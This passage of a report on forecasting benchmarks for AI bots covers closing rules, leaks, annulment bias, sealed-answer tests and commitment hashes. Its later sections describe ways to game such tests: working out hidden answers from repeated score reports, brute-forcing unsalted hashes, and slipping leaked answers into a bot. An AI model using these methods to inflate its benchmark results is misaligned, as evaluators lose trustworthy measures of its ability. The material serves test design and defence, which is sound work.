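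Organisers often don't know when an answer becomes fixed. The Nobel committee said on the Thursday, the day before the announcement, that it had reached its decision on the Monday. A question still open on the Thursday had therefore been exposed to leaks for three days. To be safe, an organiser would have had to close the question well before October and accept forecasts made without the latest news.

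### Moving the closing time afterwards

Retroactive closing avoids having to guess the date. The organiser leaves the question open until the outcome is known, then discards every forecast made after the outcome became fixed. Metaculus's draft allowed this for a question about whether a rocket launch would succeed, when nobody knew the launch date, but not for questions about whether something would happen by a certain date.

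Closing a question early can favor one answer if the timing of the event reveals something about the outcome. A rocket with a 90% chance of success has roughly the same chance in March as in June, so closing the question just before the launch treats successes and failures alike. But a question about whether a company will release a product by June 30 can resolve early only as Yes.

An example shows the bias this creates. Suppose a question asks whether a product will launch within two weeks. The chance of a launch is 20% in the first week and, if the product hasn't launched by then, 20% in the second. An honest forecaster says 36% in the first week (1 − 0.8²) and 20% in the second. The organiser closes the question retroactively if the launch happens, and averages each forecaster's score over the weeks the question was open. The table shows the weight this gives the first-week forecast,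 compared with its weight in a system that always weights each week at half.

| What happens | Probability | Weight of the first-week forecast with retroactive closing | Weight if each week always counts half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in the first week | 20% | 1 | ½ |
| Launch in the second week | 16% | ½ | ½ |
| No launch | 64% | ½ | ½ |

Under any proper scoring rule, the best first-week forecast is the weighted share of outcomes that are Yes:

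(0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½) / (0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × ½ + 0.64 × ½) = 0.28 / 0.60 ≈ 47%

So a forecaster who believes the probability is 36% gets the best expected score by saying 47%. With the weights in the last column, the best forecast is the honest 36%. The distortion is worse if only the last forecast before closing counts. The first-week forecast then affects the score only if the launch happens that week, so the best strategy is to say 100% at first and give an honest forecast a week later.

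Metaculus therefore still forbids retroactive closing when the timing affects the outcome, even if a question's own text promises it. In those cases moderators can end the question early, but forecasters keep only the points they had earned by then, as in the last column of the table. Many forecasters dislike this because a correct forecast can earn very little.

By this reasoning, a tournament could retroactively close a question about the Peace Prize, since the day of the vote presumably reveals nothing about the winner. It could not do so for a question about whether two companies will announce a merger by June 30, because the closing time would depend on the answer. If the companies sign in secret on June 10, the question could be closed as of that date, but if they never sign, it stays open until June 30. Insiders can often answer such questions early, and retroactive closing can't fix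 that without encouraging forecasters to exaggerate.

Even the rocket example is imperfect, because a long delay may indicate technical trouble. The draft acknowledges this and treats retroactive closing as more acceptable the less the outcome depends on the date.

### Ninety minutes to answer

FutureEval relies on short windows instead. During the spring 2026 season, according to Wilson, Metaculus released a new set of questions each week, one question every two hours, and kept each open to bots for 1.5 hours. It counted only the forecast standing when the question closed. In a 2024 contest, Metaculus kept each question open for 24 hours.

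Wilson says the spring schedule was used because it spread forecasting over the whole day and night. A short window also leaves less time for an outcome to become public while bots can still answer. If the outcomes of 250 questions became public at times spread evenly over the next 90 days, about three would become public during a 24-hour window. The chance of even one becoming public during a 90-minute window would be only about one in six.

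The short window doesn't stop bots from finding an answer that is already online when the question opens. On the day of the British budget leak, Reuters reported the tax rises at 11:41. A question open from 11:45 to 13:15 would have closed 23 minutes before the official publication, but every bot with a news search could have found the answer.

Metaculus also hides forecasts so that bots can't copy them. In the spring, the professional forecasters answered 100 of the bots' questions in a private tournament. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last 1.5 hours of that period. In earlier contests, according to *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking*, bots had to answer before Metaculus revealed its community forecast. Metaculus can't hide forecasts published elsewhere, however, so a bot may still find a market price for the same event.

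Both groups can use the same news because they share a deadline. But a bot does its research in the last 90 minutes, while a professional who answered on the first day will miss a leak on the third unless they come back to the question. The bots worked separately, however, while the professionals could see each other's forecasts and talk in the comments, so one who found the answer could tell the other nine. Nobody has measured which advantage is larger.

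Looking up the answer late helps a forecaster more when only the final forecast counts. In a 2025 policy contest with RAND, a research organisation, Metaculus instead averaged scores over time and encouraged people to update their forecasts. Suppose a question is open for 30 days and the answer leaks three days before the close. Someone who moves that day from 50% to 99% on the correct answer gains about 6.8 points with averaging, and 68.3 if only the last forecast counts. Averaging would help much less with a 90-minute window, because most leaks that matter would have happened before the question opened.

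### Thirty annulled questions

If a question has a problem, the organiser can annul it, which removes it from scoring. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in the spring tournament, about 9%. Wilson does not give the reasons for individual cases or report whether any involved a leak.

Under its general policy, Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when it's unclear what happened, because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is faulty, because the wording doesn't cover what happened, an unstated assumption failed, or there was no realistic way for the question to resolve as No. It doesn't score the question in either case. Other reasons are possible, but a leaked answer is not one of the policy's main categories.

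The closest published example is a Metaculus question about whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had added one before the question opened, but the question's author didn't know. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, the only option available before it introduced annulment in April 2023. Because the answer was already public, the example doesn't show what Metaculus would do about a decision that had been made but not announced.

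Of the 30 questions annulled in the spring, only one was among the 100 given to the professionals, and it was dropped because an ambiguity prevented a clear resolution. The other 29 were among the 227 questions given only to bots, almost 13% of them. Metaculus had chosen the professionals' questions mostly at random from the bots' questions, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than once in 5,000 times. One plausible explanation is that the professionals, who had three days and a comment section, pointed out faulty wording while there was still time to fix it.

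Leaks should have affected both groups about equally. If ten of the 30 annulments had been for leaks, we would expect about three of those ten to be among the professionals' questions, with only about a 2% chance of none. So leaks probably accounted for few of the annulments, if any. Many questions could still have leaked, because Metaculus could have missed the leaks or left the affected questions in.

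### How annulment can favour one side

Removing leaked questions prevents anyone from gaining from the leaked answer, but it biases the sample if one outcome leaks more often than the other. This is likely for questions about announcements. For example, somebody can leak a signed agreement, but there is usually nothing to leak if no agreement exists.

Suppose a tournament asks 100 questions about whether companies will announce a deal by a certain date, and half of them do. The answer leaks for 40% of the deals that happen and for 10% of those that don't. If the organiser annuls every leaked question, 30 Yes and 45 No outcomes remain. The chance that a scored question resolves as Yes is then

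P(Yes | scored) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

The table shows the Brier scores of two forecasters, one who always says 50% and one who always says 40%.

| Forecast on every question | All 100 questions | The 75 left after annulment |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The first forecaster gave the correct probability, but the annulments move them from 0.01 ahead to 0.01 behind, a gap that FutureSearch would call substantial. Entrants who expected the organiser to annul questions this way would also have a reason to lean towards No on every such question, including those that never leaked.

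An organiser could avoid the bias by annulling questions for reasons that don't depend on the outcome. For prizes, it could remove every question that opened after the jury had voted, whether or not anyone leaked the result. Some candidate always wins, so this would not favour particular answers. But applying the same rule to statistics would remove every nowcasting question as well as the leaked ones. The rule wouldn't work for secret deals, because a deal that never happens has no signing date to compare with the question's opening date.

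Annulment also invites complaints from people who did badly. Metaculus requires stronger evidence for claims that a question was unclear if nobody raised the problem while it was open. A similar standard would be sensible for leaks, but harder to meet, since a leak may be discovered only after the result is public. The discovery may also come too late to affect the prizes, because Metaculus's competition rules say that it generally does not change prizes or placings if it revises a resolution after announcing the winners.

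### Questions from recurring data

People who write questions by hand can leave out the riskiest ones. FutureEval's writers largely avoid entertainment questions, which excludes most filmed shows, although Metaculus says the aim is to focus on important global events. A program that writes questions from data series needs an explicit rule to leave out risky questions.

MiniBench, Metaculus's fast contest for bots, has about 60 questions every two weeks and a $1,000 prize pool. According to *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*, a program creates and resolves the questions from public sources such as stock prices, Google Trends and FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database of economic statistics. Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier than those of its main tournament. *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament* explains that by summer 2026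 the process was fully automated and most questions opened in the first few days of each contest.

The risk that an answer is fixed before it is public varies between these sources. A share's closing price becomes fixed and public at the same moment. If a monthly economic figure takes more than two weeks to compile and comes out during a two-week contest, the month it describes ended before the contest began. Every forecast of that figure is therefore a nowcast, and towards the end of the contest the statistics office may already have the number. Google has the search data behind Google Trends before anyone else does.

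Neither announcement includes a check on whether the quantity was already fixed. Such a check would be easy to automate for these sources, because a data series normally has a stated coverage period and a release calendar. It will become harder as questions become more varied, because no calendar shows when somebody will first know the outcome of a court case or a merger. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) present a system meant to go beyond recurring sources such as weather and stocks, which they say limited earlier automated questions.

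ForecastBench also uses a fixed schedule. Every night, a program adds questions to its bank and removes those that have resolved or seem poorly written. Every two weeks, ForecastBench draws a set of market questions and questions from datasets on topics such as protests, share prices and economic statistics. According to Bastani and colleagues, it draws the set ten days before forecasts are due but publishes it for AI teams only at midnight UTC on the due date. The teams have until 23:59:59 UTC that day to upload their forecasts to their own secure folders.

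Karger and colleagues explain that the ten days leave time to survey human forecasters, whose answers are due on the same date, and that the single day for AI teams gives them less opportunity to game the test. The original sets had 1,000 questions, to make answering by hand impractical. If a team left out a market question, ForecastBench filled in the crowd's forecast from the due date, so that nobody could gain an advantage just by collecting prices from the market sites. If insiders had already moved a price, a team that left the question blank received a forecast that reflected their information.

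The nightly check removes only questions that have resolved, so a question can stay in the set even if somebody already knows its outcome. Every question also has the same deadline, regardless of when its outcome is settled. If a committee votes on Monday and announces its decision on Friday, a set due on Wednesday can include the question, and the program cannot detect that the vote has already happened.

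Tournaments can time questions about official figures differently. Good Judgment Open's question on Tesla's deliveries in 2026 closes just as the year's total becomes fixed. FutureX asked in August 2026 for the exact final rate of euro-area inflation in July, according to *Futurex Online*. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, was due to report it on August 19, 19 days after July ended.

Eurostat also normally publishes a first estimate around the end of the month, and the final rate is usually the same or very close. An agent could do well by finding that estimate and repeating it. This is legitimate research, since the estimate is public and the final figure could still differ, but the question then mostly tests whether the agent can find the right press release. Another question in the same set was how many runs two baseball teams would score on August 19, which no press release could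 have given in advance.

### Bans on inside knowledge

Kalshi bars people with inside information from trading. Metaculus's competition rules instead exclude employees of Metaculus and its partners, their immediate families and people who live with them. This exclusion matters when a partner supplies the data that will settle a question. The competition rules have no clause about inside information held by anyone else, although entrants also accept the site's general terms of use. Metaculus can remove anyone it believes has cheated, but it is unclear from the rules whether using a leaked answer counts as cheating.

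The basic bot rules in Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* are more useful against a bot maker who privately learns an answer. They forbid a human in the loop, so the maker can't enter the forecast by hand. Makers may update their bots during the season, so one could in principle add the answer to the bot's instructions. But the maker would have to do this in the 90 minutes after the question appeared, or guess beforehand that Metaculus would ask it, and staff might notice the change if they inspected the code.

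None of this covers a bot that finds the answer by itself. A bot that opens a misplaced press release owes no duty to an employer, acts without human involvement, and may be working as its maker intended. Metaculus's question policy, competition rules and basic rules for bots contain no specific rule for outcomes that are fixed but not yet public. They don't require a bot to report finding one, and they don't commit Metaculus to annulling the question if it learns that a bot has. Moderators would have to use their general discretion in each case, after seeing which entrants had benefited.

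## Tests built on answers kept sealed on purpose

Some test designers look for questions that somebody can already answer, although tournament organisers try to avoid them. A designer who knows an unpublished outcome can score a forecast the same day, without waiting for events as in a live tournament. Search tools can't find the answer online, so the designer doesn't have to hide public information, as in pastcasting. However, the designer must keep the outcome secret until the last forecast is in.

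### Predicting an AI system's answers

In a 2026 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, the organisers hold sealed records of AI systems' answers to test questions, each marked right or wrong, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*. Each entrant submits a program that receives, for each record, the text of the question and a description of the system, including its name, release date and reasoning setting. The program returns the probability that the system's answer was right, without running the system. The deadline was November 20, 2026, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*.

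The organisers randomly assigned whole benchmarks to a public training pool or a private test pool, so an entrant can't train on other questions from a test benchmark. During scoring, the platform reveals a few recorded answers for each combination of system and benchmark, and tests the program on different questions. It does this with 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 answers revealed. If Bₙ is the Brier score with n answers revealed, then

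final score = 0.1 B₀ + 0.2 B₁ + 0.2 B₃ + 0.2 B₇ + 0.2 B₁₅ + 0.1 B₃₁

In the organisers' made-up example, the Brier score falls from 0.22 with no answers to 0.09 with 31, and the final score is 0.140. The formula gives half the weight to scores with three or fewer answers, so it favours programs that need little evidence.

Entrants upload code instead of predictions, so the test data can stay on the platform. The rules ban web search, and the platform hides the program's raw output and allows connections only to approved model services. A program could still recognise a well-known benchmark from the wording of a question and use any published average score for the system on that benchmark. That score is reasonable evidence about a single answer. However, one use the organisers have in mind is a hospital assessing a system on a new task, and the hospital would have no such score.

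### Sealed mathematics problems

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on solving problems rather than forecasting. It is still a useful comparison because its organisers have adopted stricter measures to keep the answers secret over three rounds.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten questions from the team's own research for a first round in February 2026. The team posted the answers in encrypted form and released them about a week later. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, but the team had tried the questions on commercial models beforehand. They turned off data sharing for training, but by their reading of the terms, Google still kept chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. Anyone could take part, and nobody verified that the AI systems had worked alone.

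The second round was stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system except through a service that retains no data. After trials on such a service, they dropped two problems because existing literature came close to giving the answers. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available without data retention, so they could not try the problems on it beforehand. The organisers also ran the final tests themselves, on freshly rented machines.

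First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* describes the latest round, which used ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. Each AI system got one attempt per problem. According to First Proof (2026), the organisers tested five systems between October 2 and 5, giving each 24 hours and no human input, and thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions. ProofCouncil, a system that combines several commercial models, solved nine problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the other three solved four, three and none. Three of the five systems, including the top two, could search the web, which is acceptable only if the solutions are not online.

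First Proof published everything on October 14, so these problems can't serve as a sealed test again. *Continual Graph Memory* also reports a later run of its own system on the same ten problems. The system worked offline and without the organisers' descriptions of the solutions, much like in a pastcast.

A proof contains more evidence of where it came from than a forecast does. In the second round, one system solved a problem with a different method from the human solution, so it can't simply have copied that solution. Several answers to another problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author so closely that they reused the paper's labels. A forecast of 97% contains no such evidence of its source, so a forecasting test depends more on keeping its answers sealed.

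### Predicting unpublished experiments

Scientific experiments are a natural source of sealed answers, because researchers often have results months before they publish them. Early studies used GPT-4. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared the model's forecasts for one large experiment with those of 119 experts. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for the model and 0.87 for the experts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. The team later reported that the correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or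 posted by the model's training cutoff.

Newer studies cover other fields. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) had models predict which of two AI research ideas would work better. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-5 predict results in newly posted preprints before search engines had indexed them. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) had models predict how changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) used the plans economists register before running a study.

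| Study | Sample | How the results were kept from the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 33 pairs of research ideas | Nobody had released the experiments | 63.6% correct |
| *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* | 79 results from 52 preprints | Not yet searchable; predictions that retrieved the paper excluded | Correlation of 0.78 |
| Bansal and colleagues | 269 changes to programs | The researchers ran the experiments themselves | Best model right about the direction of 82% |
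| Vivalt | 862 effects from 21 papers | Results released after the model's cutoff; no search | Median error of 0.053 standard deviations |

Wen and colleagues' test has the clearest seal but is very small. Their system got 21 of 33 pairs right (64%), and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The system scored 77% on 1,585 published pairs, but only 64.4% on 45 published pairs from natural language processing, the field of the unpublished experiments. Its lower score on the unpublished pairs may therefore come from the subject rather than from published results having leaked. The human comparison also used those 45 published pairs, on which panels of five experts, deciding by majority vote, got 48.9% right.

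Bansal and colleagues used much newer models. Three models proposed and made changes to programs for eight old Kaggle competitions, which are public machine-learning contests. Half of the changes were meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning its predictions and the actual changes shared about half their variance. All five underestimated large changes. Although the results were new, the models had probably read about what worked in these competitions. The study had no human baseline.

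Even a perfect forecaster would miss some of these results, because training a model involves chance. *TasteVal* (2026), a similar test, measured the effect of chance by running 24 experiments nine times each with different random seeds. A designer who seals the result of a single run should also repeat the experiment with different seeds, because otherwise bad luck could lower a forecaster's score and be mistaken for poor judgement.

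Vivalt's results were already public when the models made their forecasts, so the test relies on training cutoffs and the lack of search to keep the answers from the models. GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt did not test human forecasters on the same questions.

### Proving that the answer came first

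Entrants have to trust that the designer did not change an answer after seeing the forecasts. The designer can prove this with a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code. For a function such as SHA-256, nobody has published a practical way to work backwards from the code to an unknown text, or to find two texts with the same code. The procedure has four steps:

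1. The designer writes down the question and its answer and adds a long random string.
2. Before forecasting opens, the designer publishes the hash of this text somewhere that records the date.
3. Entrants submit their forecasts.
4. The designer publishes the text and the random string, and anyone can hash them and check that the code matches.

The random string is essential when there are few possible answers. Suppose the designer publishes only the hash of "Question 12: Yes". An entrant can hash both "Question 12: Yes" and "Question 12: No" and see which matches. An AI agent that can run code could do this in well under a second. Numerical answers are not much safer, since an inflation rate between −5.0% and 15.0%, given to one decimal place, has only 201 possible values.

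If the random string is 128 bits long, an entrant would have to try up to 2 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 7 × 10³⁸. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would take around 20 trillion years. A random four-digit number would leave only 20,000 combinations. Each question also needs its own string, because publishing a shared string for one question would let entrants work out the answers to all the others.

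A matching hash proves that the designer had written down that answer when the hash was published, but not that the answer is true or that nobody else knew it. A dishonest designer could publish one hash for Yes and another for No, then reveal only whichever answer suits them. To rule this out, the designer should publish a numbered list with one hash per question and later reveal every entry.

First Proof's encrypted answers serve much the same purpose, and nobody could plausibly find a second key that turns an encrypted proof into a different valid proof. But if the answer is one letter, some ordinary encryption methods would let the designer try a few hundred keys until one decrypted an encrypted Y as N. A hash with a random string is therefore safer for short answers.

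### How seals fail

Researchers often disclose findings before they publish a paper. Vivalt excluded any paper with a possible early disclosure, even of a single result. A preprint had reported one arm of a trial whose other arm was still unpublished. Seminar and conference abstracts had revealed findings from three more experiments, and presentation slides and a programme report had done so for another two. Some authors may also have described results to journalists. The models recalled results from some of the excluded papers but reported none for the 39 that passed the screening, which suggests that early disclosures can reach training data.

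Public registries can reveal outcomes too. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models whether 675 past cancer trials had run to completion. For a trial that stopped early, the registry's enrolment field gives the number of patients enrolled by then, so a low number suggests the outcome, even though enrolment sounds like part of the trial's design. Even when given only design fields, the models named the exact registry number of 43% to 69% of the trials. A sponsor using undisclosed trial results as a sealed test would have to check every field against the registry's history, because someone may have updated a field after the outcome was known.

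The question itself may contain clues. Some of the plans Vivalt used included results from pilot studies. Excluding the papers with pilot results removed 611 of the 862 questions but only raised GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.023, so the pilots don't explain its accuracy. The labels or order of experiments can also reveal results, for example if a designer lists the experiments from best to worst. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) instructs the model not to infer results from "aliases, ordering, omissions", but shuffling the experiments and giving them random labels is more reliable.

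Repeated scoring can reveal answers even if nobody leaks them. With a forecast p and an outcome y of 1 or 0, the contribution to the Brier score is

(p − y)² = p² + y(1 − 2p)

The entrant knows p, so they can calculate the sum of y(1 − 2p) over all questions from the score. A forecast of 50% adds nothing to this sum. Suppose an entrant forecasts 50% on all but seven questions, and chooses the other seven forecasts so that 1 − 2p equals 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64. Every combination of the seven answers then produces a different total. If the test has 100 questions and the platform reports the average score to four decimal places, the entrant can work out all seven answers from one submission, and all 100 from fifteen.

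The Stanford competition makes this harder by drawing a new sample of at most 1,000 system-question pairs for each submission. But it reports a separate score for each system and benchmark, under anonymous labels that never change, and the answers to a smaller group of questions are easier to work out from its scores. Entrants wouldn't need to see the questions, because their program could recognise each one by its text and assign it a chosen forecast. The rules ban extracting test data, and the organisers plan to review and rerun the final code, when they should notice a list of stored answers. Designers of any such test could also round the reported scores and limit the number of submissions.

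Using a commercial model also means sending the questions to its provider. In a First Proof trial, a model that solved a problem would have left a solution in the provider's records, unless the service retained nothing. The Stanford competition lets programs contact approved model services during scoring, so hidden questions can leave the platform. The platform also shows the program some of the recorded answers, which matter more than the questions. Questions that have been through many companies' servers are less suitable for the next test.

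### From sealed results to open futures

A forecaster that does well on sealed results should also do well on future results of the same kind, because its task is the same whether the uncertainty comes from ignorance or from chance. A model that can predict last month's unpublished machine-learning experiments can probably predict next month's, as long as the methods don't change much.

It is less clear whether the skill carries over to other subjects. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one machine-learning task and 0.02 on another. Each task had only about 35 ideas, so some of that difference is noise. But if accuracy varies this much between two machine-learning tasks, a score on predicting experiments is weak evidence of skill at forecasting elections or wars.

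Sealed tests also cover only a selected set of outcomes. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions from the plans behind 39 papers, but only 1,459 reached the main analysis. Most of the others had no matching number in the finished paper. A live forecaster has to deal with studies that fail or change their methods, and does not know in advance which results researchers will report.

Vivalt's models and the Stanford entrants also can't search the web, so their scores don't measure how well a system finds new evidence or updates a forecast over several months.

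The direct way to find out would be to give the same systems a sealed test and a live tournament and compare their rankings. Wen and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues, and Vivalt did not do this. The comparison would need more than the five or six models that Bansal and colleagues and Vivalt tested, because a few very strong and very weak models would produce a high correlation between almost any two tests. It would be more useful to compare systems of similar general ability, because the sealed test would then have to show which one forecasts better.
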